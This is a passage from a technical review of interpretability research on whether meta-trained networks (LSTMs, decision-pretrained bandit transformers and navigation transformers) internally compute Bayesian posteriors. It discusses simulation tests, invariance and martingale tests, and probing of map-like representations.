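Suppose a coin has landed heads, tails, heads. In the direction from network to Bayes, φ should turn the LSTM's memory into the counts (3, 2), from which the Bayesian agent predicts heads with probability 3/5. The output dissimilarity is small if the LSTM also predicted about 3/5. In the direction from Bayes to network, φ turns (3, 2) into a memory vector from which the LSTM has to produce 3/5.

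The two directions can give different results. The sequence tails, heads, heads also leads to (3, 2), but the LSTM may have stored the two sequences as different vectors. From network to Bayes, the map can send both vectors to (3, 2). From Bayes to network, φ must output a single vector for (3, 2). Because φ is trained on squared error, its output will tend towards an average of the two vectors, which may be a state the LSTM never enters. Success from network to Bayes but failure from Bayes to network therefore suggests that the network keeps distinctions that are irrelevant to the posterior. Failure from network to Bayes would mean that the network's memory lacks something the posterior contains.

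### Near-identical behaviour, one-way simulation

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. For the coin with a uniform prior, the divergence between the two sets of predictions, summed over an episode, fell from 3.178 before training to 0.006 after (zero means identical predictions). In the corresponding bandit, the gap in reward fell from 0.109 to 0.005. These are medians over ten training runs, and the other tasks gave similar results.

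Simulation worked well only from network to Bayes. For the same coin, the output dissimilarity was about 0.0006 in that direction and 0.030 from Bayes to network. The corresponding figures were 0.0002 and 0.156 for a coin with a prior that favoured one side, and 0.002 and 0.104 for the uniform bandit. Mikulik and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to memory states that are not minimal, as in the example of the reordered coin tosses.

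The failure in the bandits may have a second cause. To put a Bayesian state into the LSTM, the researchers used the map to set four components of its 512-number memory and set the rest to their averages. Those four components accounted for 96% of the variation in memory in the uniform bandit, but an action can depend on a component that varies little. With the transplanted state, the LSTM's reward fell short by 0.104, almost as much as an untrained network's. The failure could therefore mean that the network keeps distinctions it doesn't need, or that the transplant deleted something the network needs to act.

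The successful direction, from network to Bayes, is also weaker evidence than it looks. If φ can recover the counts from memory, and the network already predicts almost optimally, then a Bayesian agent started from those counts must give nearly the same outputs. This direction never changes the network's activations, so it amounts to decoding the posterior and checking behaviour. Only the direction from Bayes to network intervenes on the network, much as activation patching does, and it often failed.

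In the bandit tasks, the Bayesian counts could be decoded from a network with random weights about as well as from a trained one, so decoding them is weak evidence that the network learned to track them. The state dissimilarity from network to Bayes fell from 0.036 to 0.023 with training in the uniform bandit, but rose from 0.028 to 0.040 in a bandit whose prior favoured one arm. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network gives almost every history a different memory state, so a flexible map can recover the counts from that state. The coin results are more convincing, because training reduced the dissimilarity from 0.343 to 0.031.

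Some reviewers of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) raised related doubts in the reports that NeurIPS published. One couldn't tell whether the structural result was due to the neural network used as the map, but was satisfied after the reply. Another wanted the paper to set out alternative hypotheses, and guessed that the failed direction could matter once the agents faced tasks unlike those in training.

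### Adding a prediction objective

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second objective would tidy up an agent's memory, since reward alone can let an agent act optimally from an untidy one. They trained two agents with the same layer sizes. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a narrow bottleneck of 4 to 16 units, which feeds the layers that choose the action.

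The first agent learns from reward alone. The second agent's bottleneck holds the mean and variance of a few latent variables, which two extra networks use to predict the next observation and reward. A penalty discourages large changes between successive distributions over the latent variables. The reward signal trains only its action layers, so the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn entirely from prediction.

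The tasks go beyond fixed bandits, though all of them still have a computable Bayesian solution:

- a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls, and versions where each arm's chance of reward switches during the episode;
- the Tiger problem, in which the agent opens one of two doors for a reward of 10 or a penalty of 100, or pays 1 to listen for an unreliable clue, with a tiger that stays put or moves;
- an "oracle" bandit, in which one of ten arms pays 5 and the rest pay 1, while an eleventh arm pays little but reveals the best arm through the size of its payment;
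- a cart on a track that must infer from noisy rewards whether its goal is at the left or right end.

When an arm switches or the tiger moves, the belief concerns a changing hidden state and not a fixed θ.

Kuo and colleagues reused the simulation test, changing only the source of the inputs, which came from the Bayesian agent instead of the trained network. The table gives the state dissimilarity in hundredths, measured from Bayes to network, the direction that reveals superfluous distinctions.

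| Task | Bottleneck, reward only | Bottleneck, with prediction | Recurrent layer, reward only | Recurrent layer, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.38 | 0.81 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
| Switching bandit, identical arms | 2.38 | 1.09 | 10.26 | 4.86 |
| Fixed tiger, 80% reliable clues | 8.04 | 2.92 | 24.95 | 28.31 |
| Moving tiger, 70% reliable clues | 7.10 | 2.30 | 35.44 | 20.65 |
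| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | 53.72 | 39.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 30.51 | 13.16 | 36.02 | 32.78 |

The prediction objective brought the bottleneck closer to the Bayesian belief in every row, but it did not do the same for the recurrent layer. In the two-armed bandit, the recurrent layer ended up further from the belief than it was without the objective. Whether the gap closes therefore depends on the layer. The agent's recurrent memory still holds unnecessary information, but the summary passed to its action layers holds much less.

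The two-armed bandit shows most clearly that near-optimal behaviour doesn't determine an agent's internal state. Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return, but one agent's bottleneck was more than six times as far from the Bayesian belief as the other's. Both agents had to pass all information from history to action through this bottleneck, so even a narrow channel evidently doesn't have to encode a clean posterior.

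Prediction did not make the belief easier to decode in every task. In the switching bandit with identical arms, the error in decoding the Bayesian belief from the bottleneck was 0.19 hundredths with reward alone and 0.21 with prediction. Both errors are tiny, so the belief was available in either agent, and prediction mostly changed how much other information the bottleneck carried. The penalty on the latent distribution seems to account for part of this effect. Removing it raised the same error from 1.77 to 4.21 in the two-armed bandit and from 0.08 to 24.4 in the oracle bandit. Training the encoder on the reward signal as well brought no consistent improvement.

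In the oracle bandit, the reward-only agent did not reach the optimal policy. It learned to pull the oracle arm first but then used the answer inconsistently. The map recovered the Bayesian belief from the agent's recurrent layer with an average error of 0.0051, though this varied a lot between runs, and from its bottleneck with an average error of 0.0645. In most runs, the oracle's answer apparently reached memory but not the layers that choose the action, so probing only the recurrent layer would have made the agent look better than it was.

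Kuo and colleagues also report that the agent with prediction transferred better. They trained both agents on the moving tiger task with clues that were right 70% of the time, then tested them without further training on clues that were right 80% of the time. The agent with prediction scored −15.94 and the reward-only agent scored −25.56. In a second test, both agents first learned oracle bandits where the best arm was always among the first five. When training continued with the best arm among the other five, the agent with prediction learned faster.

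The reward-only agent may have transferred poorly because its policy was worse to begin with, not because its belief was less clean. It had already fallen short of the optimal return on the 70% tiger task and had failed to master the full oracle bandit. A better test would transfer two agents that had both reached the optimal return but had different internal states, such as the pair from the two-armed bandit.

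### Applying the comparison to a transformer

Much of the method would work on a transformer. A researcher can choose tasks with an exact posterior, give both agents the same history, and train a map between the posterior and a candidate z, such as the residual stream at the query token in some layer. An untrained network is still an essential baseline, because even an untrained transformer's activations can preserve the history.

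Transplanting a Bayesian agent's belief into a transformer takes more care than transplanting it into a recurrent network. Replacing a recurrent network's memory removes all its access to the past, but a transformer's later layers can still attend to the original history. The experiment would have to mask that attention too. Otherwise, a failed transplant could mean either that the mapped belief was wrong or that the transformer did not use it.

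The requirement that mapped states follow the second machine's transitions has no direct equivalent for transformers, because a transformer can recount the wins and losses at every step without updating an earlier posterior. Such a network would fit the two-step account, which requires an estimate before the action but doesn't require it to be carried forward from the previous step.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained some agents without a recurrent state, using feedforward networks that read a fixed window of recent steps. With a window as long as the episode, these networks nearly matched the LSTM on some tasks, including the die, and levelled off below it on others. The comparison measured only performance, so it gives no evidence about whether the networks computed a posterior before answering.

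## Bandit transformers tested as posterior samplers

In theory, a perfectly trained decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) performs posterior sampling. Bandits are a good test of whether real networks do this, because bandit posteriors have simple formulas.

### Why an ideal DPT samples from the posterior

Lee and colleagues proved the result under three assumptions. The first is that the network fits the training distribution exactly, so its output equals the true probability of each label given the history. The second is that the training data cover every history that could come up. The third is that the data are "compliant", meaning that the procedure that chose the recorded actions had access only to the history so far, not to θ.

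In a bandit, the proof is short. By Bayes' rule, the posterior in the training data is

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) · Π_i p(r_i | a_i, θ) · q(a_i | D_{i−1}),

where q is the procedure that chose the actions. Compliance means that q does not depend on θ, so its factors cancel when the posterior is scaled to add up to one. The training label is the best arm in θ. The ideal output for arm a is therefore the total posterior probability of the environments in which a is best, and posterior sampling picks a with exactly that probability.

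Violating compliance changes what the network learns. If an expert who knew the best arm made some of the pulls, the choice of arm is itself evidence about θ. Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on such histories. It behaved much like a cautious rule that avoids rarely tried arms, while the original DPT still resembled Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling.

In tasks with states, posterior sampling draws one environment per episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. A posterior sampler picks an end and walks there, but a DPT that samples a new action at every step would move back and forth in the middle. The theorem covers a modified DPT, which also receives the states and actions of the current episode and treats those actions as optimal. After one step to the left, it gives no weight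 to environments with the goal on the right. Lee and colleagues call the ordinary DPT "a convenient approximation" of the modified version. In a bandit, an episode is a single pull, so the two versions are the same.

Exact fit is the most demanding assumption. Lee and colleagues justify it with a bound on the average error that shrinks as training data grow, but the average is over histories like those in training. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a deployed network builds its history from its own choices, so that history can be quite different from those in training. They added histories generated by the partly trained network to the training data, which reduced the mismatch, and performance improved.

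### The loss determines the ideal output

Posterior sampling is the ideal only for cross-entropy, the loss that DPT uses. Wang and colleagues worked out the ideal output for two other losses, which suit continuous actions such as prices. It is the posterior mean of the optimal action for squared loss and the posterior median for absolute loss.

Suppose demand at price p is either 20 − 5p, with a best price of 2, or 8 − p, with a best price of 4. If the first market has a posterior probability of 60%, a network trained with cross-entropy on these two prices should output 2 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. A network trained with squared loss should charge 2.8, which is optimal in neither market, and one trained with absolute loss should charge 2.

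All three outputs depend on the same posterior, so the networks could in principle share their environment inference and differ only in action inference. Their behaviour can still differ greatly. If the two markets are equally likely, the posterior average is 3, and at that price both markets sell 5 units. The sale gives no information, so the posterior stays at 50% and the seller charges 3 again. This repeats forever, with a loss per round of 5 in the first market and 1 in the second. Wang and colleagues proved that such failures exist in both pricing and linear bandits. Cross-entropy avoids this failure because a random choice between 2 and 4 soon reveals which market it is.

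The researchers did not see the failure in their trained networks, and suggest that small errors in the outputs acted as exploration. The networks' actions were close to the ideal ones, but the gap widened as the number of possible environments grew. In a 20-armed bandit with four possible environments, the transformer did better than posterior sampling, whereas a network that sampled from the ideal cross-entropy output would have only matched it.

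### Weights that could do it

Other theoretical work shows that a transformer can carry out Bayesian decision-making. Lin and colleagues constructed weights that approximate Thompson sampling in linear bandits. In these bandits, each arm has a known feature vector, and its average reward is the product of that vector and an unknown vector w. The transformer's layers run accelerated gradient descent on a regression problem to find the posterior mean of w, and use a matrix square root to account for the remaining uncertainty. The required depth grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

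This is a two-step computation, but a person designed it. A separate theorem by Lin and colleagues shows that if the class of networks contains a good approximation to the target, the network with the highest likelihood on enough data will have outputs close to the target's. The theorem bounds the distance between action probabilities, so it applies equally to any other weights with the same outputs. It also assumes that training finds the highest-likelihood network.

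*Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters* (Li and Simchi-Levi, 2026) offers a rare comparison between a constructed transformer and a trained one. The task is to assign people to two treatments so that the difference between the treatments can be measured precisely. The best rule assigns people in proportion to the standard deviation of each treatment's outcomes. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1, the first treatment gets three quarters of the people. A Bayesian teacher estimates the mean outcome and the mean squared outcome under each treatment, calculates the variances, and then sets the assignment probability. Li and Simchi-Levi constructed a transformer that follows the same steps, and separately trained an eight-layer transformer to imitate the teacher.

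The trained network responded to variance in the right direction. Increasing the spread of outcomes under one treatment, while keeping its average the same, raised the probability of assigning that treatment in 95.6% of cases. Increasing the spread under the other treatment lowered the probability in 99.8%. Linear probes recovered the assignment probability from late layers, with an R² of up to 0.78 (1 would be perfect), but did not recover the teacher's means or mean squares from any layer.

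Li and Simchi-Levi conclude that the network learned the map from history to assignment directly, which may be too strong. The rule needs only the variances, and a network could estimate these from deviations without storing the mean squares, or could store the estimates in a form that linear probes miss. Still, the result shows that a network can imitate a Bayesian teacher well even when probes don't find the teacher's intermediate quantities.

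### Two properties of every posterior sampler

Chen and colleagues tested trained networks using only their outputs. They used the mixture formula, which averages a fixed rule for acting over the posterior, to derive two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

**Sufficient-statistic invariance** means that two histories with the same posterior must produce the same action probabilities. Take Gaussian rewards with known variance σ². If N_a is the number of pulls of arm a, S_a its total reward and μ_a its unknown average, the likelihood of the history is

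p(D | μ) ∝ exp( Σ_a [μ_a S_a − N_a μ_a² / 2] / σ² ).

The posterior depends only on the counts and totals, as with win-or-lose rewards. Given these, the order of the pulls and the individual rewards don't affect the posterior, so they should not affect the action either. The counts and totals also suffice for linear bandits when combined with the arms' features.

**The martingale property** means that simulating more data from one's own predictions should not change one's beliefs on average. In the earlier two-arm example, arm 1 has a 2/3 probability of being better after a single win. Another pull wins with probability 2/3, which raises the probability that arm 1 is better to 3/4, and loses with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before the pull.

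A posterior sampler's probability for action a is the expected value, given the history, of the probability that the fixed rule gives to a. Averaging this expectation over all possible continuations gives the expectation given the original history. This proof works for any reward distribution, but it requires that the continuations come from the sampler's own predictions and that the output be an average over the posterior. A network trained with absolute loss outputs a median, so it could compute the posterior perfectly and still fail.

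### The networks and the tests

A DPT does not predict rewards, so it cannot simulate its own future. Chen and colleagues therefore added two variants with a second output for the reward. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward. GDPT is trained to predict the next action and reward in histories recorded from Thompson sampling, so it learns to imitate a posterior sampler directly.

Chen and colleagues trained the three small, four-layer transformers separately on three kinds of bandit: five arms with Gaussian rewards, five arms with win-or-lose (Bernoulli) rewards, and ten arms with linear rewards and two features per arm. Histories were up to 500 pulls long, or 200 in the linear case. Some test histories came from a separate procedure (offline) and others from the network's own choices (online).

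To test invariance, they altered histories in two ways that preserve each arm's pull count and total reward. Sorting puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. Reward replacement swaps each arm's individual rewards for their average plus random noise, shifted so that the total stays the same. For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might become −0.1, 0.5 and 1.1. Bernoulli rewards have to be 0 or 1, so only sorting applies to them.

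They did this for 5,000 random environments and recorded how much each arm's probability changed. The Hotelling test, a version of the t-test for several quantities at once, then measures whether the average change differs from zero:

T² = N · Z̄ᵀ C⁻¹ Z̄.

Here N is 5,000, Z̄ is the vector of average changes and C is their covariance matrix. The vector leaves out one arm because the changes always add up to zero. A large T² gives a small p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average change were zero. To check the martingale property, they took one starting history for each setting, generated 5,000 continuations from the network's own predictions, and applied the same test to the change in action probabilities.

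The table gives p-values for offline histories of 50 pulls.

| Network and test | Gaussian | Bernoulli | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT, sorting | 3 × 10⁻¹¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| DPT, reward replacement | 7 × 10⁻²³⁰ | – | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| DPT′, sorting | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| DPT′, reward replacement | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | – | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| GDPT, sorting | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹²⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ |
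| GDPT, reward replacement | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | – | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| DPT′, martingale, 100 more pulls | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| GDPT, martingale, 100 more pulls | 7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

### Failures of invariance

Every invariance test rejected the hypothesis of no average change at the 5% level, for all three networks at every history length. The largest p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁴, for DPT on short online histories in the linear bandit. An exact posterior sampler would show no change on any history, so these networks are not exact posterior samplers for the bandits they trained on.

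Sensitivity to order does not fully explain these failures. Lee and colleagues left position markers out of their DPT and shuffled its basic bandit histories, since order carries no information there, whereas Chen and colleagues' networks learn position markers. Chen and colleagues therefore built versions of DPT and DPT′ that cannot respond to order, by removing the markers, letting every token attend to every other, and averaging the outputs over positions. In the Gaussian bandit, sorting then changed nothing, as the design guarantees, but every reward-replacement test still rejected invariance, and so did every martingale test of DPT′.

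The altered histories are also unlike those in training. A random history almost never has its rewards in ascending order. Reward replacement uses noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which has a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the original noise. A network that averages rewards correctly within the usual range but poorly outside it would fail this test. Chen and colleagues couldn't use random reorderings because the average change would be zero by symmetry in many settings. Measuring the average absolute change would avoid that problem and show how the networks behave on ordinary histories.

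Because of the averaging, the Gaussian and Bernoulli tests can also miss sensitivity to order. All five arms have the same prior, so a network that treats them alike will pass however much order affects its choices. For example, if a network always picks the arm in its last token, sorting changes its choice in most histories, but each arm gains as often as it loses, so the average change is zero. The rejections are still valid, but they detect only the part of the sensitivity that differs between arms. The linear bandit largely avoids this problem because its arms have fixed and different features.

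Chen and colleagues' conclusion about DPT also explicitly assumes that its implied reward model treats the noise level as known and the arms as stationary. A Bayesian who did not know the noise level would react to reward replacement, and one who thought the arms might drift would react to sorting. Chen and colleagues argue that DPT′ and GDPT meet this condition by construction because they predict rewards with a Gaussian output. This argument seems incomplete, since the form of the output doesn't determine the network's model of the environment. But a network that was uncertain about the noise level or expected possible drift would still be wrong about its training bandits, where the noise level was fixed and the arms did not drift.

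### Failures of the martingale property

DPT′ failed every martingale test, but a DPT′ that predicted its training labels perfectly would probably fail too. Its reward output learns the reward of the best arm, which is higher on average than the reward from pulling an arm that only might be best. In the two-arm example, after one win on arm 1, the better arm wins with probability 3/4 on average, whichever arm it is. An ideal DPT′ would therefore simulate a win with probability 3/4 for either arm, when the true probabilities are 2/3 for arm 1 and 1/2 for arm 2. After one simulated pull, the average probability that arm 1 is better falls from 48/72 to 47/72, which violates the martingale property.

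GDPT is the better test, because it learns the reward of the arm that the player pulled. It failed all the Gaussian and linear tests and all the Bernoulli tests with offline starting histories. It also failed 13 of the 15 Bernoulli tests with online starting histories. The two exceptions were a 50-pull history continued for 100 pulls (p = 0.099) and a 100-pull history continued for 400 (p = 0.094).

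Several of those 13 rejections are weak. All five tests from the 50-pull history gave p-values above 0.01, and a standard correction for running 15 tests would leave only eight rejections. But every p-value from histories of 200 or more pulls was below 10⁻²³. Each result also describes only one starting history, because all 5,000 samples continue the same one.

A mismatch between priors may complicate the Gaussian results for GDPT. Lee and colleagues' Thompson sampler assumed a Gaussian prior although the true averages were uniform, and they call it "partially misspecified". If Chen and colleagues' training histories came from the same kind of sampler, an ideal GDPT would choose actions using one prior and predict rewards using another. That alone could produce a small failure. In the Bernoulli bandit, the usual sampler's prior matches the true one. But if Chen and colleagues kept the Gaussian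 reward output there, the simulated histories would contain values other than 0 and 1.

### How large the violations are

With 5,000 samples, even a tiny average change gives a very small p-value. For DPT on sorted Gaussian histories of 50 pulls, the p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹¹² corresponds to a T² of about 525. Dividing by 5,000 and taking the square root gives 0.32, so the average change is about a third of a standard deviation in the combination of arms that shows it most clearly. The same p-value could therefore reflect a shift in probability of about 0.003 if the changes have a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 0.06 if it is 0.2.

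Total variation distance is a more relevant measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities, so a distance of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability would have to move to other arms for the two sets to match. Chen and colleagues plot this distance between each network and Thompson sampling, but give no numbers in the text. In the Gaussian bandit, the distance stayed above zero for DPT′ and GDPT on offline histories, although both networks chose arms about as good as Thompson sampling's. Even an ideal network would be expected to show some distance if the Thompson sampler used the wrong prior.

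GDPT's cumulative regret, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, also closely followed Thompson sampling's in the Gaussian bandit. Regret depends only on the average quality of the chosen arms, so moving probability between two nearly equal arms changes the distribution but hardly affects the reward. Matching regret is therefore poor evidence for posterior sampling, and the tests confirm that a model can match Thompson sampling's regret without sampling from the posterior.

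Neither test rules out an approximate two-step computation, and a direct map from history to action could fail them too. To help distinguish the two, a researcher could use probes to decode the arms' estimated averages for the original and altered histories, then check whether changes in the estimates explain the change in action. If the action changed but the estimates didn't, the history would be affecting the action through something other than the estimates. If both changed, patching the original estimates into the altered run should restore the original action.

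## How a navigation transformer finds its goal

Mazes separate environment inference from action inference better than bandits do, because the correct move also depends on the agent's position. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan trained small transformers on navigation tasks modelled on rodent behaviour and then examined their internal workings. The network trained on open rooms seems to build a map and then work out a direction, while the one trained on branching mazes seems to work out most of the answer in advance and store it with its record of the maze.

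### Rooms and mazes with unfamiliar codes

The model has three layers. The open rooms are 5 × 5 gridworlds. The tree mazes start at a root and fork repeatedly, so exactly one route connects any two places. As in decision pretraining, the model receives a history and a query state and must output the best action in that state.

Unlike the agent in Dark Room, which receives its coordinates, Fang and Rajan's networks receive only a code for each state. The code is a list of numbers standing for what an animal might sense there. The test environments use codes that never occurred in training, so a network has to work out from the history which codes belong to neighboring states. The hidden environment θ therefore includes the arrangement of the codes as well as the goal's location.

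Suppose the agent moved right from code A to B, then up from B to C, where it found the reward. If A is at (0, 0), then B is at (1, 0) and C is at (1, 1), so the goal is one step right and one step up from A. Going up first is as quick as going right first, although the history contains no move up from A. A network that only repeats recorded moves would always go right from A.

The input codes are spatially correlated, meaning that neighbouring places tend to have similar codes. The input therefore contains some of the geometry before the network processes it, so evidence that the network builds a map has to come from what the history adds.

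### Why the memory tokens cannot depend on the query

Fang and Rajan put the query token after the memory tokens and use a causal mask, so the activations at the memory tokens are the same for every possible query.

The network could still do all the computation at the query position. But the memory tokens come before the query, so if a researcher finds information about the goal at a memory token, beyond what the raw transition contains, the network must have computed it without access to the query.

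With only three layers, the model can do little processing at the memory tokens before the query position reads the results. The query position attends to the raw transitions in layer 1, the results of one layer of processing in layer 2, and the results of two layers in layer 3. No later layer reads the third layer's output at the memory tokens, so the model must compute a map, or any other result it stores there, in the first two layers.

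*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts two explanations for stored information that later positions use. In pre-caching, the network computes a feature because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the feature helps with the current prediction and happens to help later as well. Breadcrumbs can't explain the useful information at the navigation transformer's memory tokens, because the training loss applies only at query tokens and there is no current prediction for that information to help with.

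An explanation other than pre-caching is still possible. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that training develops for one position also runs at the others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They split the training gradient into a direct part, a pre-caching part and a shared part, and estimated how much each contributed to features inside a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that don't affect the next legal move, the 95% confidence interval for the contribution was 2.93 to 9.91 on their scale for the shared part and 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-caching part.

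For Fang and Rajan's networks, the direct part is zero at the memory tokens by design, but both of the other parts could contribute. For instance, a circuit that turns the query's code into a position in the room would also turn the codes in the memory tokens into positions. Pre-caching seems more necessary when the answer takes several steps of attention. Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a task in which the second layer has to use information the first layer stored at earlier tokens. When they blocked the gradients that reward storing this information, the transformers failed to learn the task.

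### A map that grows with the history

Fang and Rajan compared the vectors that the gridworld network assigns to different cells. As the history grew longer, the arrangement of these vectors came to resemble the room, with nearby cells having similar vectors. The correlation between the input codes can't account for this change, because that correlation is the same at the start of a history as at the end. Fang and Rajan call this process in-context structure learning.

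They also found that the maps of different rooms line up, even though the rooms have different codes. This alignment matters for the second step because the later layers have fixed weights. If one room's map were rotated by 90 degrees relative to another's, those layers could not read "up" from both in the same way, even if each map were perfect. The recorded moves show which code lies above which, so they contain enough information to give every map the same orientation.

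The reward had almost no effect on this map, as expected if the map represents the layout rather than cached values, which would change with the reward. The gridworld network's spatial representation therefore looks like an estimate of one part of θ, the arrangement of the codes, kept largely separate from the other part, the goal.

However, a model's activations can form a map that the model mostly can't use for a new task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight language models long random walks over a grid whose cells were named with arbitrary words. The models' internal vectors for the words came to match the grid. The researchers then added examples of a simple rule, such as mapping each word to the one two cells below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the easiest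 two-dimensional grid, 4 × 4, accuracy was only about 40%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule was not their only difficulty.

Fang and Rajan's network is more likely to use its map, because it trained on a task that needs one. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about map use in a similar setting. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on 4 × 4 grids and gave the cells new two-letter names in every sequence. One network learned to predict the next step of a random walk. The researchers tested it on loops, where it had to complete a path back to the starting cell, and set the activations of all past direction words ("NORTH", "EAST" and so on) to zero from a chosen layer onwards.

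For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when the deletion began in the early layers and 100% when it began at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the network had evidently moved everything it needed from the direction words to other tokens. By then, a linear probe could also read a cell's coordinates from the activations, with an R² of about 0.93. The two results occur at the same depth, but the deletion doesn't prove that the network uses the coordinates.

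Baumgartner and colleagues also trained networks to output shortest paths, and these kept depending on the direction words throughout, with only a gradual recovery from layer to layer. They conclude that exploration produces maps, while training on goals produces methods that depend on the path. Fang and Rajan's results don't fit this conclusion neatly, because their gridworld network formed a map even though its loss applied only to actions at the query. The choice of histories may matter more than the objective. The first shortest-path network was given only walks that visit every cell exactly once, whose regular structure it could exploit. The second started from the first one's weights and may have kept its method.

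### From the map to a move

By layer 2, Fang and Rajan could decode both the agent's position in the room and the angle from the agent to the goal. For an agent at (x, y) and a goal at (x_g, y_g), this angle is

α = atan2(y_g − y, x_g − x),

where atan2 gives the direction of the line from the agent to the goal. An angle of 0° means that the goal is directly to the right, and 90° means that it is directly above.

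The angle is already part of action inference, because it combines the goal with the query. In a grid, the angle contains more information than the set of best moves. This matters because a sceptic might suspect that a probe for the angle has only found the chosen move. From (1, 1), a goal at (4, 2) lies at about 18° and a goal at (2, 4) at about 72°, but moving right and moving up are equally good first moves towards either goal. A probe that tells these two goals apart has found something more detailed than the set of best moves.

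Fang and Rajan then cut chosen attention links between tokens and measured the effect on the network's choices. These ablations help to trace the information's route but reveal less about its form, because cutting a link blocks both coordinates and raw codes.

In behavioural tests, the network took shortcuts, meaning direct routes that were absent from its history, more than 60% of the time, against 2% by chance. Copying recorded moves can't produce these shortcuts, but computing a direction from two positions on a map can, just as it allows a move up from A in the earlier example.

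A more elaborate direct method might also find some shortcuts. The network could search for a recorded move that started at a code similar to the query's and ended at a code more similar to the goal's, then copy that move. This requires no coordinates, only the similarity between neighbouring codes already present in the inputs. However, the map improves with more context and raw similarity does not, which counts against this explanation. A stricter test would use rooms where neighbouring codes are unrelated, because this method would not work there.

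The missed shortcuts, up to 40% of cases, are not strong evidence against a map either, because a network can have an accurate map and still lose track of its position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate internal map in a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan, although earlier researchers had concluded from its illegal turns that the map was incoherent. On a difficult set of journeys, they could decode the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy, yet 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Most of the errors occurred when the signal for the current intersection became weak and signals for other intersections interfered with it.

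Put together, the algorithm that Fang and Rajan propose for the gridworld works roughly like this:

1. Use the recorded transitions to place the codes in a coordinate system that is the same for every room.
2. Find the query's position in that system, along with the position of the rewarded state.
3. Compute the angle from the query to the goal.
4. Choose a move in that direction.

The first step and locating the reward are environment inference, and the rest is action inference. The algorithm relies on the training rooms having no internal walls. A straight line to the goal is always passable, so the network never has to check whether a route exists. The same method would send an agent into a dead end in most mazes.

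In the work described here, nobody has edited the decoded angle in this network to see whether the agent turns, but the Manhattan study includes that kind of experiment. Beckmann and colleagues sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and averaged the activations in each group, which gave them a circular "goal compass" inside the network. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

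This is good evidence that a transformer can use a direction signal that is separate from its map. But the taxi network has no hidden environment to infer, because it learned the map of Manhattan in its weights, where the map was the same for every training route, and the prompt states the destination. The direction signal therefore supports only the second half of the gridworld algorithm, in which an angle determines the move. It doesn't show how a network could build a map from its history.

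### Answers stored along the route

Directions on a flat map are little help in a tree maze, because two dead ends can be side by side while the only route between them leads most of the way back to the root. The agent needs to know whether the goal is further down the branch it is on.

The best policy in a tree is simple once the agent knows the route from the root to the goal. If the agent is on that route and has not reached the goal, it should take the next step along it. If it is off the route, it should move to the parent node, one step back toward the root. For example, a maze that forks six times on the way to each dead end has 127 places. The route from the root to a goal at a dead end passes through 7 of them, counting both ends. The correct move from the other 120 is always to go back.

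Fang and Rajan found that the maze network seems to use this fact. The reward affected its internal representations more strongly than in the gridworld, and memory tokens for transitions on the route from the root to the goal carried a tag. They propose a two-stage algorithm. While processing the history, the network tags the tokens on the root-to-goal route. When the query arrives, the network looks for memory tokens that contain the query state. If those tokens have the tag, the network follows the route. Otherwise, it moves to the parent node.

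To test this, Fang and Rajan restricted attention in the last layer to memory tokens that contain the query state. If the network waits until the last layer to compare the query with the goal, it could no longer attend to the rewarded token and its choices should get worse, unless the agent is next to the goal. If the answer is already stored at the tokens for the query state, the restriction should do little harm. The results support the second possibility, and they conclude that the network caches intermediate results in its memory tokens and retrieves them at decision time.

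The restriction leaves one other route open, because the query position can still attend to the rewarded token in layers 1 and 2 and could carry the goal's identity from there to layer 3. Applying the same restriction to the query position in every layer would close this route. The tags are strong evidence that some of the computation happens at the memory tokens, because the query can't have influenced the tags.

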